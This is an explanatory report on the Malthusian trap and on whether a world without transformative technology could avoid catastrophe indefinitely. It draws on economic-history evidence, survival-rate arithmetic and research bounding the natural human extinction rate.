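# The Malthusian trap and whether a world without transformative technology could last indefinitely

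## What the question means

The Malthusian trap is a state in which higher output leads to population growth rather than a lasting rise in income per person. Economic historians use the idea to explain why living standards rose so little in most societies before the Industrial Revolution. It also bears on whether a world that never goes through another transformation on that scale could last for thousands of years, or much longer, without a catastrophe.

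Informed people disagree about whether a world without transformative technology could last indefinitely, partly over facts and partly over what the question means. Some picture a world of farmers, others one with antibiotics and nuclear weapons. Some would say the world had lasted if anyone were still alive, while others would also require cities and hospitals. A few hold that such a world would be a catastrophe even if nothing ever went wrong in it. It also matters whether "indefinitely" means a thousand years or a billion.

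The English clergyman Thomas Malthus made a narrower argument in his *Essay on Population* (1798), against William Godwin's hope that a more equal society could end poverty. Malthus assumed that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. He argued that population, if nothing checks it, grows geometrically, while food grows only arithmetically. If a population doubles every 25 years, and farmers increase their output by the size of the original harvest every 25 years, then after a century there are sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Population cannot outgrow the food supply for long, so something has to hold it down, and Malthus expected misery and vice to do it. He thought no reform could remove the pressure "even for a single century". His argument concerns how well people can live and does not predict extinction,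 so a population stuck at a poor standard of living might last for a very long time.

### Two worlds without transformative technology

An untransformed world is one that never gains technology that radically changes the human condition. It might have pre-industrial technology, with most people farming and power coming from muscle, wood, wind and water. Or it might stay near today's level, with electricity, vaccines and fertiliser factories. This report is mainly about a world near today's level, because it could follow from the present without first losing existing technology. Most of the historical evidence comes from the pre-industrial world, because farming societies lasted for roughly 10,000 years before industry, and industrial ones have existed for little more than two centuries.

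That evidence is an imperfect guide to present risks. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) points out that humans have survived volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, while the greatest extinction risks now come from human activity. A long record of surviving volcanoes is little evidence that humans would survive nuclear weapons. The record can also overstate present risks, since a modern state can vaccinate against some diseases that a medieval one could only endure.

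Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

- *Extinction*: humanity dies out and leaves no meaningful successor. He takes 100,000 years as the period to consider.
- *Recurrent collapse*: civilisation falls and recovers, over and over, without end.
- *Plateau*: technology levels off and the human condition stays broadly as it is. The levelling-off might come near the current level, or after a good deal more growth that still stops short of a radical change.
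- *Posthumanity*: technological or economic development changes the human condition radically, for example in population size, life expectancy or people's control over what they experience.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies possible futures a little differently from Bostrom. Its status quo trajectory, in which civilisation stays broadly similar to its current state, is close to his plateau. Its other classes are catastrophe trajectories, technological transformation trajectories, and astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth.

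Baum and colleagues admit that "status quo" is fuzzy. It could mean that the state of the world stays the same or that its trends do, and over a long period the two are incompatible. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 than when he wrote. A world that continued its trends would therefore soon look very different from the present. So they require that neither the state of civilisation nor its underlying trends change radically, and that an observer from today would still broadly recognise it. This definition allows changes that offset each other. For instance, the effects of environmental damage and better technology might cancel out, leaving the population about the same size.

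A world without transformative technology could last as a plateau or as a cycle of collapses. Both works describe a lasting plateau as unlikely, though Baum and colleagues do not rule it out.

### What might last, and what might end it

"Lasting" can refer to the survival of the species, of an organised civilisation, or of present living standards. Each of these can be lost while the ones before it survive. Baum and colleagues describe survivors of a catastrophe who have neither agriculture nor industry, and others who farm but have no industry. The species survives in both cases. In the farming case, some organised civilisation might also survive or re-emerge, but present living standards are lost. The Malthusian trap threatens living standards most directly. Under recurrent collapse, the species survives but organised civilisation is repeatedly destroyed, which someone who cares mainly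 about civilisation would hardly call lasting.

The events that could end these things also differ in size. A global catastrophe does serious damage to human life worldwide. Definitions vary, but Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that they tend to centre on a large loss of life, such as a tenth of humanity, and that most would include the Black Death. In a collapse, a wide area loses its large-scale organisation and most of its industry, but some people survive. Every recorded collapse has been local in Bostrom's sense, with other advanced societies carrying on elsewhere, so a global one would be new.

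Even a catastrophe that killed most people could fall far short of extinction. Bostrom imagines a disease that kills everyone it infects, but some groups quarantine themselves in time. If 95% of people died today, about 400 million would be left, twice Bostrom's figure for the world population in the year 1. They might fare terribly, but they could in principle rebuild, whereas after extinction, Bostrom writes, "a comeback is impossible".

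Cremer and Kemp are wary of sharp distinctions between these categories. They argue that nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe would permanently change humanity's course, and that one catastrophe can set off others. This is a fair objection to sorting wars and plagues in advance into the survivable and the terminal. It has less force when the categories only describe outcomes, but then the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If "without catastrophe" means that no event ever kills a tenth of humanity, a world could suffer several such events in ten thousand years and still have people, cities and universities at the end.

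### Whether stagnation is itself a catastrophe

On one view, the answer to the question is no, whatever the facts about disease or war. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. His later typology, as Cremer and Kemp report it, lists plateauing among the ways to fail. Humanity is supposed to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Never reaching it is an existential catastrophe on this view, even if nobody dies early.

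The argument behind this takes the value of a future to be the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. *Is existential risk a useless category* (Torres 2020) describes a future in which technology advances for another decade and then stalls for good. Medicine has cured heart disease and Alzheimer's, life expectancy is 95, and about 8 billion people at a time live this way for a billion years. That means some 84 million births a year, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ lives in total. Bostrom and others have sketched another future, in which humanity's descendants spread between the stars and run conscious minds on computers. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. If each life counts the same, the stalled world achieves about one part in 10⁴¹ of the value that was possible. Extinction tomorrow would achieve nothing further, but the difference between that and the stalled world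 is tiny compared with the value of 10⁵⁸ lives.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on an effective altruism discussion forum, accepts this conclusion outright. It treats indefinite stagnation as an existential catastrophe, with a loss comparable in scale to extinction.

Torres intends the billion-year scenario as an objection. The people in it live long lives with more opportunity than anyone has had before, and it seems strange to call their world a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp make the same complaint about a definition that groups a nuclear war that ends humanity with a billion sustainable, equitable years without major technological progress. They think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. "It all depends on one's notion of potential," they write, and someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality may see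 no great loss in a future without further technology. The objection is to using the sum as the test of what counts as a catastrophe, not to the sum itself. It seems right about the people living in such a world, since they would have no reason to regard their condition as a disaster. One commenter on Torres's paper agreed that the scenario was no existential catastrophe, provided that humanity did not permanently lose the ability to leave Earth, which would make its extinction inevitable.

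"Potential" is also ambiguous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. On that definition almost nothing destroys potential, because some tiny chance of recovery remains. She gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. She concludes that potential should mean expected value, in which each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. On this definition, stagnation is a catastrophe only if it makes a later transformation very unlikely. A plateau of 10,000 years followed by a good transformation uses up only a thousandth of one percent of a billion-year future.

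How a world comes to stagnate also matters. Greaves's list of paradigm cases includes a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Far fewer people would defend a pre-industrial world reached through such a disaster than would defend Torres's.

Another forum essay, *Existential risk is badly named*, proposes distinguishing extinction risks from stagnation risks, because most ethical views give priority to preventing extinction, while the priority of preventing stagnation is open to dispute. Greaves notes, however, that the badness of extinction depends on contested questions, such as whether it is a loss that future people never come to exist, and how much suffering weighs against happiness. The distinction is still useful, because estimating how long an untransformed world would survive does not require settling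 the ethical question of whether it would waste humanity's potential.

### The arithmetic of lasting

That estimate starts from the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it *r*, and suppose for now that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and for small *r* this is very nearly

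exp(−*rT*),

where exp is the exponential function, so that exp(−1) is about 0.37. Everything depends on the product *rT*, the hazard that has built up over the whole period.

At a hazard of 0.1% a year, *rT* is 1 over 1,000 years, and the chance of lasting that long is 37%. Over 10,000 years *rT* is 10, and the chance falls to about one in 22,000. At a hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, a figure from research on natural causes of extinction, *rT* is 0.115 over 100,000 years, and the chance of lasting is 89%.

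| Hazard rate per year | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% | 32% |

The formula applies to any kind of event, so the same world can belong in different rows for different events. It might face a global catastrophe once in a thousand years on average and extinction once in a million years. Two people who use "catastrophe" for these different events could agree on the facts and still give opposite answers about whether a catastrophe is likely in the next 10,000 years.

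An untransformed world can end through transformation as well as catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the yearly chance of transformation is 1%. The combined rate is 1.1%, and the chance that the world is both intact and untransformed after 1,000 years is about 0.002%. Yet catastrophe would come first in only about 9% of cases (0.1 divided by 1.1). Someone who says that such a world cannot last may therefore be expecting new technology rather than disaster. If we ask instead whether a world that *never* transforms could avoid catastrophe, we set the chance of transformation to zero, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years is again the 37% in the table.

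Assuming that *r* stays constant above zero rules out surviving forever, because the chance of lasting *T* years approaches zero as *T* grows. A falling hazard can make indefinite survival likely. If *r* began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total hazard over all future time would be about 0.14, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be 87%. Much of the disagreement about an untransformed world is over whether it could reduce its hazards in this way using only the tools it already has.

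For people who stay on Earth, "indefinitely" can mean at most a few hundred million to a few billion years. Baum and colleagues estimate that the planet will become uninhabitable in that time as the Sun grows warmer and larger. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a world needs a constant hazard below about 1 in 14,000 a year, and to have the same chance of lasting 500 million years, it needs one below about 1 in 700 million.

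## How the Malthusian trap works and what the historical record shows

Hazard rates measure how long a world might go without a catastrophe, but not how people would live in the meantime. The Malthusian model describes a balance between population and land that keeps most people poor. This balance restores itself after a disturbance, so the model is also relevant to how long a poor world could last.

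### The model

The model starts from a fixed amount of land. When more people work the same land, they have to farm poorer soil or farm the good soil more intensively, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. A simple way to write this is

w = A / Nᵃ,

where *w* is income per person, *N* is the population and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much crowding reduces income. If *a* is 0.5, four times as many people have half the income each. *A* stands for everything that raises output from a given amount of land and labour, including better ploughs, new crops and safer roads.

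The second assumption is that a population grows faster when people are better off, because they have more children and fewer of them die early:

yearly population growth = b × (ln w − ln w₀).

Here w₀ is subsistence income, the income at which births equal deaths, and *b* measures how strongly population growth responds when income departs from it. Because ln is the natural logarithm, the response depends on the proportional gap between income and w₀.

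The population stops changing only when income equals w₀. Putting w₀ into the first equation gives a long-run population of (A/w₀)^(1/a). Better technology raises this population but doesn't change w₀, so in the long run it leads to more people with the same income as before.

This balance is stable. If income is above w₀, the population grows and crowding lowers income. If income is below w₀, the population shrinks, and income rises because each survivor has more land. The two equations also give the speed of the return. While technology stays the same, a 1% rise in population lowers income by *a*%. If *x* is the gap ln w − ln w₀, the population grows at *bx* a year, so the gap shrinks at *abx* a year, which is a constant fraction *ab* of its size. Half of the gap is gone after ln 2/(ab) years, which economists call the half-life.

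If technology keeps improving at a rate *g* a year, income settles where the gap equals g/(ab) instead of falling all the way back. It settles there because the population then grows just fast enough to cancel each year's improvement.

### What sets subsistence income

"Subsistence" is a slightly misleading word, since births can equal deaths at an income well above bare survival. The level of that income depends on the combination of Malthus's two checks. Positive checks raise the number of deaths, through famine, disease, war or exhausting work. Preventive checks lower the number of births, through late marriage, contraception or abstinence.

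Most statistical studies give each check its own equation, as Pfister and Fertig (2020) explain in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*. The birth rate is c₁ + γ ln w, so it rises with income, and the death rate is c₂ − δ ln w, so it falls with income. Setting the two equal gives

ln w₀ = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ),

and the *b* of the simple model is the sum γ + δ. A society therefore has a higher subsistence income if people have fewer children at any given income (a lower c₁) or die sooner at any given income (a higher c₂). Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, and couples begin to marry later, so that there are five fewer births a year per thousand people at every level of income. Then ln w₀ rises by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. In the long run people are 28% richer, and there are 39% fewer of them.

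Five extra deaths a year per thousand people would have the same effect on income. According to the theory, filthy towns and frequent wars make the survivors richer, while better hygiene and vaccines make people poorer if they go on having as many children as before. A world with modern medicine and pre-industrial birth rates would have a very low subsistence income, so people in a world without transformative technology could remain comfortable only if they kept birth rates low.

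In England, population seems to have adjusted to hard times more through the preventive check, including later marriage, than through famine and other causes of death. Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, built a model of the English economy in which people decide whether to marry and then how many children to have. Based on earlier estimates, he assumed that births and marriages respond to income about twice as strongly as survival does.

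### A worked example

In a population that starts in balance, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.02, the product *ab* is 0.01, so 1% of any remaining gap closes each year and the gap's half-life is about 69 years.

Suppose a new crop doubles *A*. Income doubles at once, and the population begins to grow by about 1.4% a year. As the land fills up, income falls to its old level, by which time the population has quadrupled. Now suppose an epidemic kills a third of the population. The survivors have more land each, and their income rises by 22%. Their numbers then recover and the gain disappears. The table shows both paths, with initial income and population set to 1.

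| Years after the change | Income after *A* doubles | Population after *A* doubles | Income after a third die | Population after a third die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| 69 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| 139 | 1.19 | 2.83 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 208 | 1.09 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Steady progress does a little better. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, the gap settles at 0.001/0.01, and income stays about 10% above subsistence. The population meanwhile grows by 0.2% a year, which is slow by modern standards but would multiply it by almost 500 million over 10,000 years. Steady progress can therefore keep income above subsistence for centuries, but not for anything like 10,000 years while people depend on the same land.

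### Why the trap can last

Malthus did not predict extinction. According to Econlib's *Thomas Robert Malthus*, he wanted to know why humans do not die off when the odds seem so heavily against them. The equations suggest that they survive because a shrinking population raises the income of those who remain, which prevents a final crash. A poor farming society may face other threats, but the trap alone could keep it poor for as long as the land stays fertile.

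A society can still reach the trap suddenly. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models farmers who settle a new habitat and take no steps to limit births. At first they have surplus food, sometimes for a long time, and birth and death rates hardly change. Food shortages then rapidly raise deaths and lower births during a brief transition. After that, the society enters a Malthusian phase "of indefinite length", in which people live shorter and worse lives. Those who lived through the transition might well call it a catastrophe, but it ends in a stable population.

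France is an example of this persistence. Deseau quotes the historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie, who estimated that the French population grew by only 2 million between 1300 and 1700. The population suffered enormous losses in that period but recovered each time.

So the same mechanism that keeps people poor also helps them recover from disasters. But the Malthusian model assumes that survivors keep their technology and that the land doesn't change. In other models, people exhaust the soil or forest they live on, and their numbers can overshoot and collapse. The Malthusian model also leaves out events that kill everyone at once.

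### Density and income before 1500

If the model is right, regions with better soil or better tools should have ended up more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested both predictions across the territories of present-day countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured land quality by how much of the land is arable and how well its soil and climate suit farming.

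The effect of technology on population was harder to isolate, because a large population also has more people to come up with inventions, so the causation may run both ways. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the date when people in each country took up farming, known as the Neolithic Revolution, which began as early as 10,000 years ago. An early start allowed some people to stop producing food and work on writing, metals and government instead. The countries that started early had more advanced communications, industry and transport in the years 1 and 1000.

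Population density was consistent with the theory. Among 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.09% more people per square kilometre, and 1% more productive land with 0.58% more. Some third factor might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor also used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that each region had in prehistory. In the 96 countries with such data, the estimated effect of a 1% longer history of farming on density rose to 2.08%.

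Income data for 1500 were available for only 31 countries. Among them, land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% higher population density but only 0.04% higher income. A 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher density and 0.16% higher income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar over time. Where technology advanced most between 1000 BCE and the year 1, density rose over the next thousand years and income hardly changed.

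The study covers too few countries to rule out an effect of technology on income. The margin of error around the 0.16% includes a true effect of about 0.4%. But the difference between technology's effects on density and on income is large, and it appears in all three years.

The underlying figures are a more serious worry, because nobody counted most of these populations. Collins (2013), in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, reports anthropologists' criticism of the population atlas that Ashraf and Galor used. Its compilers put Mexico in 1500 at no more than 5 million people, and dismissed other scholars' estimates of 18 to 30 million as out of line with other populations at "comparable levels of culture". If historians guess the size of a population from its level of development, a link between development and density is partly built into the data. Collins nonetheless doubts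 that better numbers would change the result much.

### England and the Black Death

England has much better records, and the plague of 1348 was close to a natural experiment. It struck regardless of English wage levels, so the change in wages afterwards is good evidence of how a smaller population affects income.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that the Black Death reduced the English population by 32%. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. Between those two decades, the real wages of unskilled building workers rose by about 0.70% for each 1% fall in population. This is the *a* of the simple model, somewhat larger than the 0.5 in the worked example. At that rate, losing 32% of the population by itself raises wages by about 31%.

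The plague kept returning, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300. Wages rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This is evidence that technology had not improved in the meantime, because with better technology England could have supported the same number of people at a higher wage.

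Bouscasse and colleagues used this reasoning to measure productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given land, labour and capital. They estimated how wages respond to population, then treated any remaining lasting change in wages as a change in productivity. They found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The date when growth began is less certain than the overall pattern. In their simplest model, the chance that it began before 1640 is only 59%, although their fuller models all favour 1600.

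The method assumes that employers competed for workers and paid them what their labour was worth, a strong assumption for a country that still had serfs in 1348. A constant degree of underpayment would not affect the result, but if employers lost power over time, the resulting rise in wages would look like a rise in productivity. Using other wage and population series made little difference.

For more than three centuries, English wages fell when the population grew and rose when it shrank, while technology had almost no effect on them. This is good evidence for the first equation, in which crowding lowers income. There is much weaker support for the second, in which income drives population growth.

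### How strong the trap was

English workers earned 161% more per day in the 1440s than in the 1270s. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this rise added only about 3 percentage points per decade to population growth, and their range of plausible values includes no response at all. A second version of their model allows for people working fewer days a year after the plague, so that yearly incomes rose by only 70%. In that version, the response was stronger, at about 5 points per decade. The half-life of a disturbance is 356 years in the first version and 115 years in the second.

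Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019) used data on up to 17 European countries between 900 and 1870 and reached a very different conclusion in *Malthus was right*. They estimated that incomes and populations closed 2 to 3% of any gap each year. Their summary on VoxEU gives half-lives of 11 to 12 years, but at that rate a gap takes 23 to 35 years to halve. Even that is several times faster than in England.

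Deseau addressed this disagreement with a model of the English economy that has a half-life of 112 years, or between 64 and 230 years with low or high estimates of how people responded to income. He then applied standard methods for measuring convergence to historical income, population and city-size data for many economies. Half-lives clustered around 120 years from the 11th century to the 18th, but some places differed a good deal. Spain's half-life, for example, was under 50 years.

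| Estimate | Place | Gap closed per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | up to 17 European countries | 2–3% | 23–35 years |
| Worked example above | none | 1% | 69 years |
| Deseau, model | England | 0.6% | 112 years |
| Deseau, data | many economies, most common value | 0.6% | about 120 years |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked vary | England | 0.6% | 115 years |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked constant | England | 0.2% | 356 years |

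Deseau attributes the difference to data and method. Madsen and colleagues filled gaps in their records by interpolating between different kinds of sources, whereas he used the figures as their original compilers gave them. The studies may also differ because they make different assumptions about the level to which income returns. Subsistence income can change, for instance when a state becomes more orderly or a disease disappears. If a study ignores such changes, a move to a new equilibrium may look like a very slow return to the old one. Deseau names this as the main threat to his own results, and he tried to guard against it by controlling for lasting differences between countries, trends they shared and the presence of a state.

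The slower estimates seem more believable, at least for England. With *a* at 0.7, a half-life of 25 years would mean that doubling income makes a stationary population grow by almost 2.8% a year, enough to double every 25 years, as in Malthus's own example of unchecked growth. In 15th-century England, workers were better paid than they had been for generations, yet the population took more than a century to recover. Recurring plague explains part of the delay, but Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for plague in their model and still found that population responded weakly to income.

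A weak trap allows long golden ages. Estimates that account for changes in the number of days worked imply that productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double the pre-industrial wage, and 6% would quadruple it. Bouscasse and colleagues think this could explain the golden ages of ancient Greece and Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic. They write that wages sink back over several centuries once progress falters.

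The disagreement matters much less for a world that has to last thousands of years than it does for European history. If technology stops improving while incomes are well above subsistence, a half-life of 115 years leaves practically none of the gap (measured in logarithms) after 1,000 years. A half-life of 356 years leaves about a seventh of it after 1,000 years and practically none after 10,000. Even a very weak trap eventually brings incomes back to subsistence, unless something changes the relationship between income and population growth.

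### What historians object to

Many historians dislike the model. Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, explains why in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, on his blog ACOUP. Readers kept telling him that it made no difference whether Rome governed better than Sparta, since population growth would soon make everyone equally miserable. He accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises given unlimited time, but farming societies have had only a limited time. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, and people were still starting to farm new land when industrialization began. He notes that world population rose more or less continuously and never settled at a ceiling.

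Devereaux argues that populations within any one society grew so slowly that an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the Malthusian limit. He grants that wages rose after the Black Death, and he counts this among history's "Malthusian interactions". But he doubts that scarcity did much to cause such plagues. Trade routes, crowded cities and unfamiliar germs mattered more, and a European population 10 or 15% smaller might have died at much the same rate.

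Some evidence suggests that societies were seldom in equilibrium. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Stephen Broadberry, who studied seven centuries of income data for six European countries. They found many periods of growth before 1800, as well as substantial declines. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* concludes that climate, migration, disease and war often kept early populations far from the Malthusian balance.

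Economists tend to reply that this is how a Malthusian economy should look. DeLong (2023) made this case in *Yes: Pre-Modern Economies Were Meaningfully "Malthusian"*, replying to another critic, the writer Rafael Guthmann, who had found three great waves of rising and falling living standards in 4,000 years of Western history. DeLong simulated an economy in which technology improves by 5% a century, population responds to income, and random shocks stand in for plagues and good harvests. In one run, living standards rose for 500 years, crashed, and then barely changed for 400 years. Chance alone produced this pattern, though a historian might look for the causes of such a golden age and dark age.

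The simulation shows that long waves are compatible with the model, but not that the model explains them. A theory that allows any pattern of ups and downs would be hard to refute by observing those patterns. The comparison between density and income could have contradicted the theory but did not, which makes it useful evidence.

The steady growth of world population is also weaker evidence against Malthus than Devereaux suggests, because a population can grow for thousands of years while most people remain close to subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues cite figures that put world population growth at 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which in their model requires productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade. Progress that slow would have kept incomes only about 7% above subsistence with a half-life of 115 years, and about 23% above it with a half-life of 356 years.

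Devereaux has a better point about comforts. When farmers produce more food than they need, some people can leave farming and make other things. Grain per person may return to its old level, but people can still end up with tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, where their ancestors had thatch and a well. DeLong similarly allows that average income is permanently higher if people develop a taste for luxuries that do not lead to more surviving children. Both are describing societies that are still in the trap, but living conditions can differ greatly between two societies in which births equal deaths.

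### How the regime ended

Industrialisation did not free England from Malthusian pressure at once. The population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Between 1730 and 1800, productivity rose substantially, yet real wages fell slightly. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that population growth held wages down because more workers had to share the same land.

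The importance of land fell first. In 1560, almost nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, which all need land for food, fodder or trees. Coal needs very little land. By 1700 it supplied half of the roughly 169 petajoules used, and the steam engine later allowed it to replace muscle power. By 1850 energy use had reached 1,835 petajoules, more than nine-tenths of it from coal. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution and by only 0.29% in 1860. In the simple model, this means *a* was falling, so extra people reduced income by less.

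With a lower *a*, technical progress also raises wages much more, because the gap settles at g/(ab). On the pre-industrial estimates, productivity growth of 6% a decade would have raised wages fourfold in the long run. With land as unimportant as it had become by 1860, the same growth would have raised them eighteenfold, even if people had kept having more children as they grew richer.

In the late 19th century the relationship between income and births reversed, and richer people began to have fewer children. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* summarises one explanation from unified growth theory, which tries to cover both the Malthusian era and modern growth in a single model. As technology advanced, schooling became more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and educate each for longer. Educated workers then sped up technical progress, which raised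 the value of schooling further. Bouscasse and colleagues add that wives may have gained more say within marriage.

The second change matters more because a negative *b* reverses the pull towards subsistence, while a smaller *a* only weakens it. If population growth falls as people become richer, a society above w₀ begins to shrink, the survivors become richer, and it shrinks faster. The old balance is no longer stable, and nothing in the two equations stops the decline. A world that stayed near today's technology would therefore be free of the Malthusian trap for as long as birth rates stayed low, but its population could fail to replace itself.

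## The case that a world without transformative technology could last

Nothing in the Malthusian model would permanently end a society, so how long a world without transformative technology could last depends on dangers outside the model. The most hopeful view is that those dangers are small, excluding any from technology that nobody has built yet.

A commenter on the forum essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* wrote that the "risk of literal extinction for reasons other than AGI seems vanishingly small". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of what people can do. The commenter meant only the foreseeable future, and still thought several kinds of global catastrophe were moderately likely over decades, including some that could disrupt civilisation for millennia. The closest other route to extinction the commenter could imagine was advanced biotechnology,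 which would probably take many decades to arrive without AI. The commenter therefore thought it made sense to pause AI for at least that long, since humanity would run little risk of dying out in the meantime.

Extending this from decades to thousands of years takes more argument. Humans have lived with asteroids, eruptions and disease for some 300,000 years, so the natural chance of extinction in any one year must be low. The gravest new dangers would come with technologies not yet invented. These are mostly transition risks, which arise from passing through a change, so a world that never made the change would avoid them. It would still face state risks, which build up the longer it stays as it is. The main ones are pandemics and existing weapons, which could kill billions of people without killing everyone.

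There is good support for the claim that these dangers would leave survivors. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews research on what could kill everyone and reports no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so as the primary cause. The disease would have to reach nearly all humans and kill or sterilise almost all of those it infected. He also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Forecasters recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would aim a missile at the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. But ÓhÉigeartaigh allows that a pandemic might contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters, and that a nuclear war would leave the world much less able to deal with the next threat.

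### What the survival record rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long record of survival to estimate how high the total extinction rate from natural hazards could be before such a record became implausible. They did this rather than estimate the risk from each hazard separately, because any list of hazards might leave something out.

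Suppose the yearly chance of natural extinction has always been *μ*. By the survival formula given earlier, the chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*μt*). If *μ* were 1 in 14,000, then over 200,000 years *μt* would be about 14.3, and the chance of surviving would be less than one in a million. If *μ* were 1 in 87,000, *μt* would be 2.3 and the chance would be 10%. Our survival is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the first rate, but merely unlikely under the second.

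A longer record gives a tighter limit on the extinction rate. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and fossils found more recently in Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though the skull has some primitive features. The genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, goes back about 2 million years. An annual extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 would give a 10% chance of surviving that long.

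| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate at which survival has a 10% chance | Rate at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

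These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10% is the chance of a record this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high. To estimate the latter, we would also need some idea of how likely the various rates were before looking at the record.

The lowest limit also depends on the assumption that earlier species faced about the same rate of extinction as we do. Most species in the genus did not last its full 2 million years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at how long individual species survived. Human species and their close extinct relatives had a median span of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. With a constant hazard, those spans imply a yearly extinction rate of between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Their highest estimate for mammals in general is about 1 in 560,000.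 Modern humans should face a lower risk than most mammals because we have a wider range, a larger population and a more varied diet. A natural rate of around one in a million a year therefore seems much more plausible than one near the cautious limit of 1 in 14,000.

### Whether the record is only luck

Even if the natural extinction rate were high and almost every species like ours died out early, any species still around to study the question would find that it had survived so far. Our own survival may therefore show only that we have been lucky.

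Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that a species must pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past, and by varying how long that step takes. If the step takes a million years on average and the species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, hardly any such species would reach it. Those that did would have reached it exceptionally quickly, so they would typically look back on only about 1,000 years of history. A species with a 200,000-year history is therefore still good evidence against a high extinction rate. When the step comes by chance at a constant rate, the correction never changes the limits by more than a factor of two, however slow the step is. At most, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000.

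The reply fails if developing science takes a fixed time. If no species could do science before its 200,000th year, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, however high the extinction risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has less than a one in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who thinks we were that lucky has to explain why an early start on science would have been even less likely. Archaeology suggests the timing was flexible, since art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

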